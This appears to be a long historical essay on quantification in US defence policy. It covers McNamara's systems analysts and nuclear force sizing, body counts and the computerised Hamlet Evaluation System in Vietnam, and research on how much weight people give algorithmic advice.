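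The analysts then estimated the damage from attacks of different sizes, assuming one-megaton warheads aimed at cities to kill as many people as possible. The table gives McNamara's figures from the mid-1960s, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Extra deaths per extra 100 warheads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
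| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 25 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 21 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 11 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 6.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 3.8 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 2.3 |

The first warheads would fall on the largest cities, and later ones on smaller and smaller places. McNamara said that beyond about 850 warheads, the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Doubling the force from 400 warheads to 800 would raise the share of industry destroyed by only three percentage points. Enthoven called this the "flat-of-the-curve" argument, and McNamara could use it to refuse almost any request for more missiles.

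*How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith, gives a later version of the estimates. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, 100 warheads would now kill 15% of the population and destroy 59% of industry, and 200 would kill 21% and destroy 72%. The objective had also changed, to killing 20 to 25% of the population and destroying half of industry. On these figures, 200 delivered warheads would meet the 20% population target but not the 25% one. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged that the threshold was the Secretary's judgement, which the President and Congress had accepted.

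Other assumptions in the table mattered as much. One was that the Soviet Union had few fallout shelters. McNamara also published figures for a nationwide shelter programme, under which 400 warheads would kill 21% of the population. Interpolating between the rows shows that killing a quarter of the population would take about 330 warheads without the programme and about 560 with it.

The physics was uncertain too. The Natural Resources Defense Council later simulated an attack on Russian cities with the 192 warheads of a single submarine, using three models of how people die in a nuclear explosion. One model, which assumed everyone was in reinforced-concrete buildings, estimated about 18 million deaths. A standard model of blast damage gave 35 million, and a model that included mass fires gave 54 million. Nobody has been able to find out which is closest. No one could check the accuracy of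 the number that limited the American arsenal, so people must have trusted it for other reasons.

### From warheads delivered to missiles bought

The table counts only warheads that reach their targets, so the analysts also had to work out how many the country should buy. They did this best when they changed the question the services were asking. In 1966 the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compared Minuteman II missiles, kept in underground silos, with Polaris A-3 missiles, carried by submarines. The figures are ten-year costs in millions of dollars per thousand pounds of payload.

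| Payload counted | Minuteman II | Polaris A-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the country owns | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Only what is on alert and works | 6.2 | 31.8 |
| What is left after a light Soviet attack | 6.9 | 31.8 |
| What is left after a heavy Soviet attack | 62.0 | 31.8 |

Minuteman costs a third as much to own as Polaris, but counting only the missiles that would survive a heavy attack on the silos, Polaris costs about half as much, because submarines at sea are hard to find. Seeing this takes no advanced mathematics once the costs are listed side by side. RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* likewise argues that asking useful questions and inventing good alternatives matter more in systems analysis than the calculation, although analysts tend to forget this because they spend most of their time calculating.

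The United States bought far larger forces than the warhead calculation required. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that 400 one-megaton weapons could destroy a third of the Soviet Union's population and half its industry, and that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Some of the excess was insurance against a surprise attack or Soviet missile defences, but some was political. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), Kennedy asked why McNamara wanted 950 Minuteman missiles if a smaller force would do, and McNamara answered that it was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". He settled on 1,000. Air Force commanders had wanted several thousand, so the calculation probably did more to block their requests than to determine the final figure.

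Military men had made similar estimates before McNamara arrived. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists 232 warheads for Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, and "a few hundred" missiles for General Maxwell Taylor, a former Army chief, in 1960. The Navy and the Army both wanted a smaller nuclear force than the Air Force did, which would have left more money for ships and soldiers. Neither man's figure determined the size of the nation's forces, but an estimate of about the same size became policy when it came from the office that wrote the budget.

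### Where the office got its authority

McNamara had most of the power he needed before he hired any analysts, because a 1958 law had strengthened the Secretary of Defense's authority over the armed services. He thought the real obstacle was "the absence of the management tools needed to make sound decisions" (quoted in Trask and Goldberg, *The Department of Defense, 1947-1997*, 1997). His main tool was the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS), which Hitch first applied to the 1963 budget.

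Until then the Pentagon had budgeted one year at a time, by service and by type of expense, such as pay or supplies. A Secretary could see what the Navy spent on personnel but not what the country spent on deterring a nuclear attack. PPBS grouped spending by mission, so that Air Force missiles and Navy submarines appeared side by side, and projected the full cost over five years, which exposed the later costs of weapons that were cheap in their first year. Stanford Graduate School of Business summarizes the book's main idea as basing decisions on explicit criteria of national interest instead of compromises among institutions.

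Under this system, the Secretary's analysts also made their case before the military did. Each year McNamara sent the President draft memoranda on the size and shape of the forces. *Country Policy Planning and Program Budgeting Memoranda, 1968* outlines a process in which drafts went through the Systems Analysis office to the Secretary, and only then to the services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed forces) for comment. A general who disagreed had to show what was wrong with someone else's figures. *Civilian Control*, a chapter of a history of McNamara's Vietnam policy, recounts how newspapers noticed in 1962 that he, rather than the Chiefs, now explained military strategy to Congress. McNamara later said that overruling the Chiefs had never bothered him, even when they were unanimous.

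Hitch and Enthoven also insisted on their own information. Enthoven's staff made independent cost estimates for the B-70 bomber and the anti-missile system that were much higher than the services'. He also got his analysts security clearances so they could study raw intelligence instead of summaries. This was probably wise. McNamara created the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1961, and Mescall (1995) finds in *A Function of Command*, a history of the agency, that it tended to shape its analyses to suit what military leaders wanted to do.

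The services responded by building their own analysis staffs. In 1966 the Navy set up a systems analysis division under Elmo Zumwalt, who later led the Navy, and the Air Force created a similar staff. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, spent most of a year comparing every way of limiting the damage from a nuclear attack, from interceptors to fallout shelters. Kent writes in *Thinking About America's Defense* that he did this for the Pentagon's research office, which was competing with Systems Analysis, and that he concluded offensive weapons dominated the nuclear balance. If officers had thought the method was only a disguise for civilian power, they could have kept attacking it from outside. They hired analysts partly because they had to and partly, it seems, because some of them found the analysis useful.

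### The record on particular weapons

The analysts' best case was the cancellation of the B-70, a bomber meant to fly higher and faster than any fighter. In an interview in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven retells their argument that bombers sit on a few known bases, where Soviet missiles could destroy them before they took off. The Air Force replied that crews could take off on a warning and turn back if it was false, which no missile could do. Enthoven answered that a bomber has to take off on a warning because it is so vulnerable on the ground. The plane would also have been exposed in flight to the new Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, which had shot down a high-flying American U-2 in 1960. The reasoning holds up well, but the B-70 was already in trouble because President Eisenhower had cut the programme back.

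The TFX, later the F-111, went badly. McNamara wanted the Air Force and Navy to share one fighter to save money, although both services had reservations. In 1962 the officers who evaluated the bids recommended Boeing's design, but McNamara chose General Dynamics, whose two versions had more parts in common. When Congress's auditors asked for the cost studies behind the choice, they found that he had relied largely on his own judgement. The Navy's version became too heavy for aircraft carriers, and Congress stopped paying for it in 1968. The Air Force's version became a capable bomber, but the Pentagon ended up with fewer than 600 of the more than 1,700 aircraft it had planned.

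Even Enthoven and Smith conceded that the aircraft "has not been a success". According to *Too Little McNamara?*, Barrett's review of their book for *Time*, they blamed McNamara for straying from his own principles by letting the two services demand more than one aircraft could deliver. This explanation has some merit, but the same kind of explanation can excuse any failure of the method.

While the Senate was investigating the contract, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, wrote to the White House that "the debate must be shifted from a question of merits" to whether soldiers and contractors would dominate elected government. He thought the public could not decide the merits. He may have been right about the contractors, but McNamara's office had promised to replace influence with analysis, and it was now defending its choice by appealing to its right to decide.

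The C-5A transport aircraft was a test of whether better contracts could stop manufacturers from promising low prices and then charging more. In 1965 Lockheed agreed to develop and build it for a price fixed in advance, having bid far below its real costs because it expected to renegotiate. In November 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, a civilian cost specialist in the Air Force, told a congressional committee that the overrun could reach $2 billion. His estimate was about right, and the Air Force abolished his job the following year. The Air Force eventually bought 81 aircraft instead of about 120.

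Enthoven still defended the contract. He said that Boeing had lost the competition because it bid honestly, and that it then built the 747, a plane of similar size, with its own money and within its estimates. This is too kind to Boeing, because the 747 nearly bankrupted the company. Fixed-price contracts also assume that the buyer can recognise an unrealistic bid, and the Pentagon had accepted one.

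Some of the office's best-argued numbers had little effect, even while McNamara was in charge. Western governments believed that the Soviet bloc had enough divisions to overwhelm Europe. The analysts saw that the Soviet army had perhaps twice as many men as the American army but about ten times as many divisions, so its divisions had to be much smaller or half empty. When they counted men, tanks and guns, they found the two alliances roughly equal. Enthoven complained years later that people still believed in the Soviet hordes. He thought this belief suited the services, which were used to counting units and gained from a frightening enemy, as well as allies who did not want to pay for more troops.

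The government also went against its analysts' calculations on missile defence. Enthoven's office found that a nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of Americans whether the country defended no cities, 25 or 52. In his 1967 speech McNamara said that a large system would only lead the Soviet Union to build more missiles, then announced a small one to defend against China. President Johnson was under pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs, and many historians regard the Chinese threat as a pretext.

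### What the officers objected to

In 1963 General Thomas White, a former head of the Air Force, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that he feared "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls" defence intellectuals who had never faced an enemy. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had built the nuclear navy, told Congress that the American colonists would never have revolted if they had considered cost-effectiveness. Both argued that war depends on morale, surprise and leadership, which analysts cannot count and so tend to leave out.

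Enthoven replied that experience has limits too. A man who has spent his life developing bombers will probably want more bombers, and when a new weapon such as Polaris appears, nobody present argues for it because the admirals command aircraft carriers and the generals command bombers. He did not think officers were less intelligent than anyone else, and he later found doctors much the same. His argument is persuasive about choosing weapons but weaker about using them, where the officers had knowledge that RAND lacked.

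People also generally thought the civilians tailored their analyses to decisions McNamara had already made, according to a biography of him on PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site. The TFX fits this complaint. The warhead calculation fits it only partly, because the threshold was McNamara's own judgement but the curve flattens whatever threshold he chose.

Officers also distrusted the data, with good reason. In the 1966 memorandum McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have between 660 and 1,000 intercontinental missiles in 1971, but it had about 1,500. The military's forecasts were no better. Air Force intelligence had predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles for the early 1960s, but by the autumn of 1961 satellites had found only a handful. The analysts did plan for errors in their forecasts. Enthoven says McNamara built an extra Minuteman factory that he expected never to use, because it was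 cheaper than building missiles for a threat that might not come.

### When the backing went

McNamara's position weakened before he left in early 1968. *McNamara, Clifford, and the burdens of Vietnam, 1965-1969* (2011), the official history by the Office of the Secretary of Defense Historical Office, describes how his cost-cutting programmes lapsed and his favoured weapons were rejected as the war took up his time and damaged his reputation. He still ran the budget system, but that did not guarantee that the President and Congress would accept his figures once they had lost confidence in him.

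Richard Nixon had campaigned on a promise to "root out the whiz-kid approach" from the Pentagon, but his Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, kept Systems Analysis and PPBS when he took office in 1969. Laird gave each service a budget ceiling and let it draft its own programme, which the analysts then reviewed. According to a published account quoted in Acquisition Talk's *How McNamara's top-down structure was flipped, but equally insidious forces prevailed* (2020), the services now made the proposals and the Secretary's staff wrote papers on the issues they raised. Under McNamara, the staff had made the proposals and the services had responded.

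The office had the same methods and many of the same staff, and nobody had shown that its calculations had become less accurate. Yet its influence fell as soon as it stopped writing the first draft. This is good evidence that its authority depended mainly on its place in the budget process, though not proof, because a new party had come to power earlier that year, the defence budget was shrinking, and Vietnam had discredited almost everyone associated with McNamara. But if its authority had come from accuracy, Laird would have needed to find errors, and he didn't look for them. He thought the services would manage better if they had a say.

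PPBS had less influence in civilian departments than at the Pentagon. President Johnson, impressed by the Pentagon, ordered those departments to adopt the system in August 1965. They had to write programme memoranda, project their spending for several years and submit special studies. Few had analysts who could do this, whereas McNamara's people had been able to draw on more than a decade of work at RAND. Congress went on voting money under the old headings, and the Bureau of the Budget, which received the papers, made most of its decisions in the old way, so an official who ignored the studies lost very little.

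The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was the system's best-known critic. In *The Political Economy of Efficiency* (1966) he argued that budgets settle conflicts over whose preferences will prevail, and that an analyst who measures efficiency has to take somebody's goals as given. Grouping spending into national programmes also moves power towards whoever defines the programmes. In *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (1969) he argued that nobody knew how to meet the system's requirements, because every agency had to analyse everything at once. He wanted good studies of particular policies and thought the paperwork was getting in the way.

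His criticism of centralisation describes the Pentagon well, but in the civilian agencies the numbers mostly did not shift power to the centre. There the system was closer to the ceremonial procedures that Meyer and Rowan later described in schools. In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget, which had replaced the Bureau, told agencies that they no longer had to submit the papers. The Pentagon kept the system, which the Secretary still used to decide what the services could buy.

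## Counting progress in Vietnam: the Hamlet Evaluation System

McNamara's analysts had compared weapons for hypothetical wars, but in Vietnam President Johnson wanted to know whether the United States was winning a real one. In earlier wars a general could often answer by looking at a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) contrasts Vietnam with Normandy in 1944, where Allied commanders could measure the ground they held and count their troops ashore and the Germans they had killed or captured. South Vietnam had no front line, and many of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, fought part-time around their own villages. American officers tried many other measures of progress. The best known were the count of enemy dead and a monthly grade, compiled by computer, for every hamlet.

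### The body count

According to the BDM Corporation's *A Study of Strategic Lessons Learned in Vietnam* (1980), written for the Army, counting enemy bodies began in 1962 to make casualty reports more acceptable to the press. Its source was General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968. The count became part of the strategy in February 1966, when President Johnson met Westmoreland in Honolulu and pressed him for a way to measure progress. Westmoreland left with written goals for the year, which were to raise the share of people living in secure areas from 50% to 60% and to wear down communist forces as fast as they could field new men.

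In a war of attrition, if the enemy gains 8,000 men a month and loses 10,000, his army shrinks by 2,000 a month, and a commander can work out when it will be too small to fight. American planners called the point at which losses overtook recruitment the crossover point. Commanders can use a body count to judge how near that point is, provided the count is roughly accurate and the Americans can raise it by fighting harder.

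Many officers doubted that the body count was honest. One general quoted in the BDM study called the figures "grossly exaggerated by many units" and blamed McNamara and Westmoreland's interest in them. In many units an officer's efficiency report and his share of combat support depended on his body count. The study compares this pressure to a commander's order that nobody in his unit have venereal disease. The unit reports no cases because soldiers avoid the doctor, and they catch hepatitis from treating one another with dirty needles.

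The pressure may also have affected whom soldiers shot. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) cites a 1970 internal report by the Army's general counsel, which concluded that there was "a certain inescapable logic" to the accusation that the body count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire. The totals also mixed civilians with insurgents, so a high count could mean that a unit had killed many of the people it was supposed to protect.

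A count of the dead could also do harm by being too low. After the cease-fire of 1973, Washington relied on quick operational reports of South Vietnamese battle deaths, which showed only half of South Vietnam's official totals because units reported the rest late. By this count, the fighting in 1974 was 75% less intense than in 1972. Officials gave the figures to congressional committees as evidence that the peace agreement was working, and the BDM study calls them the rationale for cutting aid to South Vietnam's forces that summer. Congress was tired of the war and might have cut the aid anyway, but it did so with a badly wrong picture of how hard its ally was fighting.

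Daddis thinks historians have exaggerated the Army's dependence on body counts. The Army also tracked captured weapons, open roads, patrols and defectors, among other things, and civilian agencies added the price of rice and the number of kidnappings. Nobody knew how to combine these measures. In October 1967 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that strategists wanted a single "victory index", and that senior intelligence officials had failed to construct one but had orders to keep trying. Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* cites the report while looking for the origin of an old joke, in which a Pentagon computer is asked in the late 1960s when America will win and answers that America won several years earlier.

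### The analysts who disputed attrition

The second condition was that the Americans could raise enemy losses at will. McNamara doubted this by November 1966, when he wrote that the data showed no prospect of wearing down the enemy faster than it could recruit and infiltrate men, with either 470,000 or 570,000 American troops there. His Systems Analysis office set out the reasons in a monthly journal, the *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprinted every article.

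For a May 1967 article, the analysts classified 56 firefights from 1966 by how they had started. In 37 of them the enemy had ambushed or assaulted an American force, and in 7 more the Americans had run into well-hidden positions that surprised their commander. The analysts then read the official reports on 77 American operations, which gave enough detail to classify only 38% of the enemy casualties. Of these, excluding the ones caused by air strikes, artillery and mines, 62% came from fights that the enemy had sought. An independent Army study of other battles found that the enemy started 88% of them.

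The enemy therefore largely controlled his own losses. If they became too heavy, he could attack less often, wait in the jungle and rely on mortars and small raids. Enthoven compared this to the American bombing of North Vietnam. The North could affect how many planes the Americans lost per flight, but the Americans controlled their monthly losses by deciding how many flights to make.

In September 1968 the office tested whether the Americans controlled the fighting, using monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968. If they did, enemy deaths should have risen when American and allied units carried out more operations. The number of large operations explained almost none of the monthly variation in enemy deaths, and the number of days that battalions spent on operations explained 39%. The number of enemy attacks explained 84% of that variation and 87% of the variation in American deaths.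 The office estimated that the communists could keep fighting for at least three more years at the loss rate of early 1968.

The Army's staff replied that the comparison was unfair. An enemy attack is by definition a fight, but an American operation might last weeks and include a dozen fights or none, so the number of attacks was bound to track casualties more closely than the number of operations did. This is a good objection. The staff also argued that an army that uses its initiative mainly to avoid battle does not have the initiative. The analysts answered that this was true of a war like Korea, but that a guerrilla army can win by outlasting its opponent, so it most needs to control its own losses. The first study avoids the Army's statistical objection because it examined who started each fight, though its 56 fights were not a random sample. The statistical pattern did not appear in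 II Corps, one of the four military regions.

The conclusion held up well. The BDM study judges that the attrition strategy failed because North Vietnam had enough men and determination to rebuild its forces after each offensive, and because those forces could limit their losses. The study relies heavily on Enthoven's and Thayer's later writings here, so it does not independently confirm the conclusion. It adds that the allies gained more control over casualties after the Tet Offensive, the communist attacks across South Vietnam in early 1968.

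The studies had little effect on the way Westmoreland fought. According to Barrett, Enthoven's office also produced pilot studies showing that, even taking the inflated body counts at face value, the enemy had enough men to fight on for years, but the Joint Chiefs dismissed the office's informal work on the war. Its study of the bombing of North Vietnam came only after the government had committed to the bombing. Later estimates from the same office suggest why the bombing hurt the North so little. In 1967 the North spent about $479 million on supplying its forces in Laos, replacing destroyed trucks, repairing bomb damage and air defense, while its allies sent it $1,030 million in aid.

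About 350 copies of the journal went out each month to the White House, the CIA, the State Department and commanders in the field, and 52 of the 55 recipients who answered a 1968 questionnaire called it useful. Its first page stated that it was not an official publication and did not necessarily reflect the Secretary's views, but some readers still complained that its wide distribution "implies its acceptance by the Secretary of Defense" and so gave it more credibility.

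This is a fairly clear case of an accurate number that lacked authority, although McNamara's doubts complicate it. He largely agreed with his analysts, but Westmoreland kept what the BDM study calls a virtual "blank check" until after Tet. The analysts' office had written the first draft on missiles, but on the war it commented on the plan that Westmoreland's headquarters wrote.

### A letter for every hamlet

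Besides the bombing and the ground battles, the war included pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. American and Vietnamese officials had reported on it jointly since May 1964. Their reports concentrated on places where pacification work was under way, so it was easy to miss a hamlet where government control weakened after the teams left. In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a better system, and the CIA based it on a scoring matrix the Marines were already using.

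The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) began in January 1967. Every month the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet there against standard criteria covering its military, political, economic and social condition. The grades ran from A for the most secure to E for the least, with a separate mark for hamlets under Viet Cong control. Provincial staff reviewed the forms, and a computer in Saigon compiled them. Unlike in the earlier system, superiors could not change a grade, and advisers did not have to agree their grades with the Vietnamese officials whose work they were in effect judging. The advisers still depended on interpreters, and on those officials for much of their information.

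There were more than 10,000 hamlets, and according to a RAND report quoted by Nextgov, the system produced about 90,000 pages a month. Someone in Washington could see the whole countryside as a table of letter grades and follow the share of people living in A and B hamlets from month to month.

### What the Simulmatics study tested

In 1967 the Army wanted people who had no part in running the system to find out whether the advisers' grades could be trusted, so it hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool directed the work, and the team began collecting data that August. They visited 18 provinces and 40 district advisory teams, while students from Saigon University interviewed people in the hamlets. The researchers could compare the adviser's grade for a hamlet with the views of a resident, the hamlet chief and their own analysts.

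Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) wrote in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* that they were testing reliability and not validity, since nobody had an independent standard of how pacified a hamlet really was. "In the absence of such criteria," they wrote, "validity is impossible to prove." If the adviser, the chief and the visiting student all thought a hamlet was safe because the Viet Cong there kept quiet, the study would have counted the grade as reliable even if they were wrong.

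Within that limit, the team judged the system basically sound for the country as a whole and for areas down to the district, and its security ratings reasonably reliable for following trends. Observers agreed less clearly on development, which covered matters such as schools and health care. Some specific indicators looked questionable when applied to a single hamlet. Advisers who knew some Vietnamese or worked beside a civilian adviser gave more reliable ratings.

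The study also found no sign of inflated grades. An adviser who wanted to show progress would probably raise his grades during his tour, but the researchers found no upward drift. They still recommended that headquarters ask for accuracy without seeming to ask for progress, judge officers on their candour, and let advisers change grades without having to justify it to anyone.

Later accounts are less favourable. In a 1985 memoir, the Vietnam veteran David Donovan described overworked advisers who left the questions to subordinates, rushed through the forms and raised their answers over time to feign progress. The journalist Don Oberdorfer considered assigning "definite numbers to pure guesses", including hamlet grades, among the great absurdities of the war. Nextgov also writes that the wish to see progress put pressure on the people gathering the data.

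These accounts can't all be right about the system as a whole, but they may describe different districts. Pool and colleagues studied 40 districts early in the system's life, and Donovan saw one small part of it. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, because scores tended to fall from 1970 to 1972, the years they studied, which is hard to explain if most advisers were inflating them. The BDM study concludes that the system gave very good data on trends, and reports that the grades showed setbacks in 1972 and were back at their 1969 level by the end of 1974. The grades did contain information, since *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* used them as a measure of territorial control and found that they helped explain where the insurgents killed civilians.

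Uncritical use of the figures may have been a more common fault than inflated ratings. In a 2011 book, Daddis argued that the people who collected the data were mostly conscientious, but that commanders relied on summary statistics without asking what the figures implied about their policies. Pool and colleagues had encouraged this kind of use. They warned that some indicators were doubtful for single hamlets, but still suggested that advisers could use the reports to pick priority areas for military operations.

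### From answers to a grade

Two studies in 1968 found that the advisers' subjective grades did not always match actual conditions, so the government hired a defence consulting firm to produce a more objective measure. In the revised system, which began in July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly, and the computer, rather than the advisers, calculated the letter grade.

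Most of the questions belonged to 19 submodels, each covering one subject. For each submodel, the computer began with a flat prior, giving each of the five classes from A to E a probability of 20%. It then used Bayes's rule to update these probabilities from the answers. A table for each question showed how often each answer would occur among hamlets of each class. The computer multiplied the probability of each class by the matching figure from the table, then rescaled the five results to add up to 100%.

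These figures are invented to show the method. Suppose an adviser gives an answer that 50% of A hamlets would give, along with 30% of B, 10% of C, and 5% each of D and E hamlets. His next answer is one that 60% of A hamlets would give, along with 30% of B, 20% of C, and 10% each of D and E hamlets.

| Class | Points | At the start | After the first answer | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
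| A | 5 | 20% | 50% | 71.4% |
| B | 4 | 20% | 30% | 21.4% |
| C | 3 | 20% | 10% | 4.8% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 5% | 1.2% |
| E | 1 | 20% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Expected score | | 3.00 | 4.15 | 4.61 |

The expected score is the average of the points, weighted by the probabilities. After the first answer it is 5 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.05 = 4.15. The computer rounded to the nearest whole number, so the hamlet would get a 4, or B, for this submodel. To update the probabilities after the second answer, the computer multiplies 0.5 by 0.6, 0.3 by 0.3 and so on, then divides each product by their total, 0.42. The expected score rises to 4.61, which rounds to 5, or A.

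The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one was left. To combine two, it took their average and rounded down, so an A and a B gave a B. A hamlet with submodel scores of 4.70 and 4.49 would therefore get a B, and one with 4.70 and 4.50 would get an A. The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores, and military planners received only the final letter for each hamlet.

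The results of this mechanical-looking procedure depended on tables that came from officers' opinions. For one submodel, for example, a survey told officers in the field that they had "been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor" and asked them for the probabilities. Their answers varied widely. The designers averaged them after discarding any that were more than two standard deviations from the average, which removes only the most extreme answers. In the invented example, if the officers had thought that half of A hamlets and half of B hamlets would give the second answer, the score would have been 4.48 and the hamlet would have stayed a B.

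Two other assumptions were doubtful. The flat prior treated very insecure hamlets as just as common as fairly secure ones, although of the hamlets near a boundary in Dell and Querubin's data, most were close to the A-B or B-C line and only 3% were close to the D-E line. Multiplying the answers together assumes that each one is separate evidence. If two questions about Viet Cong activity nearly always get the same answer, the second adds almost no information, but the computer counts it in full and so assigns too high a probability to its classification.

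In Theodore Porter's terms, the revision replaced the adviser's discretion with a rule. Advisers could still slant their answers, but the probability tables were classified, so they could not see how an answer would affect the grade. This made the system harder to manipulate, and it also kept advisers who thought a grade was wrong from working out which assumption had produced it.

### Just above and just below the line

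Dell and Querubin used the rounding to study the effects of the letter grades. A hamlet that scored 4.49 was hardly different from one that scored 4.51, but the two could receive different letters. If planners treated such hamlets differently, the letter was the likely reason. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an Army post in Washington. The advisers' answers survived on computer tapes that might have been destroyed if not for a lawsuit involving IBM. With the tables and the answers, the two economists could reproduce every rounded score and calculate how far each hamlet had been from the nearest cutoff.

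The letter grades mattered most for air strikes. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence, and commanders planned most of these in advance to fill a quota. Until 1968 planners had to answer detailed questions before assigning a flight, but the military shortened the procedure as the air war grew. Planners had many flights to assign and little time for each, which is the situation in which Espeland and Stevens's theory predicts that officials will rely on a common scale.

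In the quarter after the computer assigned the grades, the share of months in which bombs or shells landed near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cutoff between grades than for hamlets just above it. The average share was 28%. Before the grades were assigned, the two groups were alike in bombing, Viet Cong attacks and nearly everything else. The gap also varied from cutoff to cutoff, according to Dell and Querubin's approximate monthly chances of a hit.

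| Line | Just above | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| A-B | 5% | 10% |
| B-C | 25% | 30% |
| C-D | 50% | 50% |
| D-E | 55% | 75% |

The best evidence that the letter caused the difference comes from 1969, when the new system was on trial. The computer calculated the scores in the same way, but nobody circulated them. Hamlets just below a line were then no more likely than those just above it to suffer strikes in the next quarter or over the rest of the American war. So the gap came from planners seeing the letter, not from a real difference between hamlets on either side of the line.

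This nearly meets the test of a number that changes decisions without adding information. Two hamlets just on either side of a line received different letters even though they hardly differed. Planners could not see when a B was a narrow miss, but B hamlets were on average less secure than A hamlets, so it was reasonable for someone who had only the letter to give it some weight. The fault lay mainly in the rounding, which removed information a careful planner would have wanted.

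### What the bombing did

Because near-identical hamlets received different amounts of bombing, Dell and Querubin could also estimate its effects. They measured outcomes using the hamlet questionnaire, other military records and opinion surveys conducted by Vietnamese interviewers. The table shows the estimated change when a hamlet goes from no strikes to the average level, which was strikes in 26% of months.

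| Outcome | Average across hamlets | Estimated change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present | 19% | +15 |
| Active Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 |
| Village committee posts all filled | 84% | −21 |
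| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |

The guerrilla squads matter most because their members came from the village itself, so fighters arriving from elsewhere cannot fully explain the increase. American generals had argued that firepower would shrink the insurgency and break its morale. The estimates suggest that bombing near villages produced more insurgents and weakened the government the Americans were trying to build up.

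These figures are less precise than they look. Being just below a line raised strikes over the rest of the war by only 4.4 points, so the table scales up the observed differences about sixfold, assuming that the effect grows in proportion to the bombing. For the guerrilla squads, the data are consistent with a rise of about 5 to 49 points. Some other estimates, such as the effect on people leaving their hamlets, are too noisy to distinguish from zero. But the direction is consistent across separate kinds of records. In the opinion surveys, people in hamlets just below a line reported more Viet Cong terrorism and rated their police less effective. To check whether American advisers might have slanted their answers to justify the bombing, Dell and Querubin looked at the year after the Americans left, when South Vietnamese officials were still collecting the data. The estimated effects in that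 year were about the same.

Strikes also made a hamlet less secure, so the adviser next reported worse conditions, the hamlet's score fell and it became more likely to be struck again. An adviser who checked a hamlet's E grade a year later would probably have found it accurate. Law school rankings could be self-fulfilling in a similar way.

### How far the letter reached

Air Force histories show that planners weighed a hamlet's letter grade alongside the commander's goals for the region, the safety of friendly forces, the position of combat battalions and enemy movements. A hamlet with a known Viet Cong headquarters would have been a target whatever its grade, so the grade could matter only for strikes where the planner could have gone either way. Dell and Querubin's study is therefore evidence about bombing with little intelligence. Around the line between C and D, the letter made no visible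 difference, though they had few hamlets there to study.

The letter grades did not determine where troops went either. In the quarter after the grades came out, hamlets just below a grade cutoff saw no more American or South Vietnamese ground operations, naval attacks, local defence units or development teams than those just above it. Ground operations did increase near bombed hamlets over the following years, probably because soldiers went where security had worsened. After a long search, the two economists found only one other programme that had used hamlet grades directly, the Accelerated Pacification Campaign, which began in 1968 and tried to drive the Viet Cong out of D and E hamlets. It used grades the advisers had assigned themselves, before the computer began calculating them.

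## Experiments on when people follow algorithms and when they resist them

Dell and Querubin showed that a computer's letter grade changed where bombs fell in Vietnam, but they could not show whether planners trusted the grade because a computer had produced it or would have trusted an officer's grade just as much. Psychologists can test this by giving two groups of people the same number and telling only one group that it came from an algorithm. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments comparing algorithms with people as sources of judgement, mostly on members of the public. Two of the best known seem to contradict each other. In one, people became less willing to use a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while in the other, people gave a number more weight because they thought an algorithm had produced it.

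### Measuring the pull of advice

In one common design, a participant makes an estimate, sees some advice and then estimates again. Researchers calculate how far she moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, and the advice is 163. If her second answer is 152, she has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so her weight on advice is 0.45. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Researchers usually count values above 1 as 1 and moves away from the advice as 0.

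The measure is erratic when the first guess is already close to the advice. If the advice is 163 pounds, someone who starts at 160 and moves one pound toward it scores 0.33, while someone who starts at 163 gets no score because the distance to the advice is zero.

How much weight people should give advice depends on its source. If the advice is one guess from a random person who is about as accurate as they are, they should move their own estimate roughly halfway toward it, a weight of 0.5, because the errors in the two guesses partly cancel out. In practice, people move only 30 to 35% of the way. If the advice is the average of several hundred guesses, they should nearly abandon their own estimate. People can therefore give an algorithm more weight than they give a person and still give it far too little.

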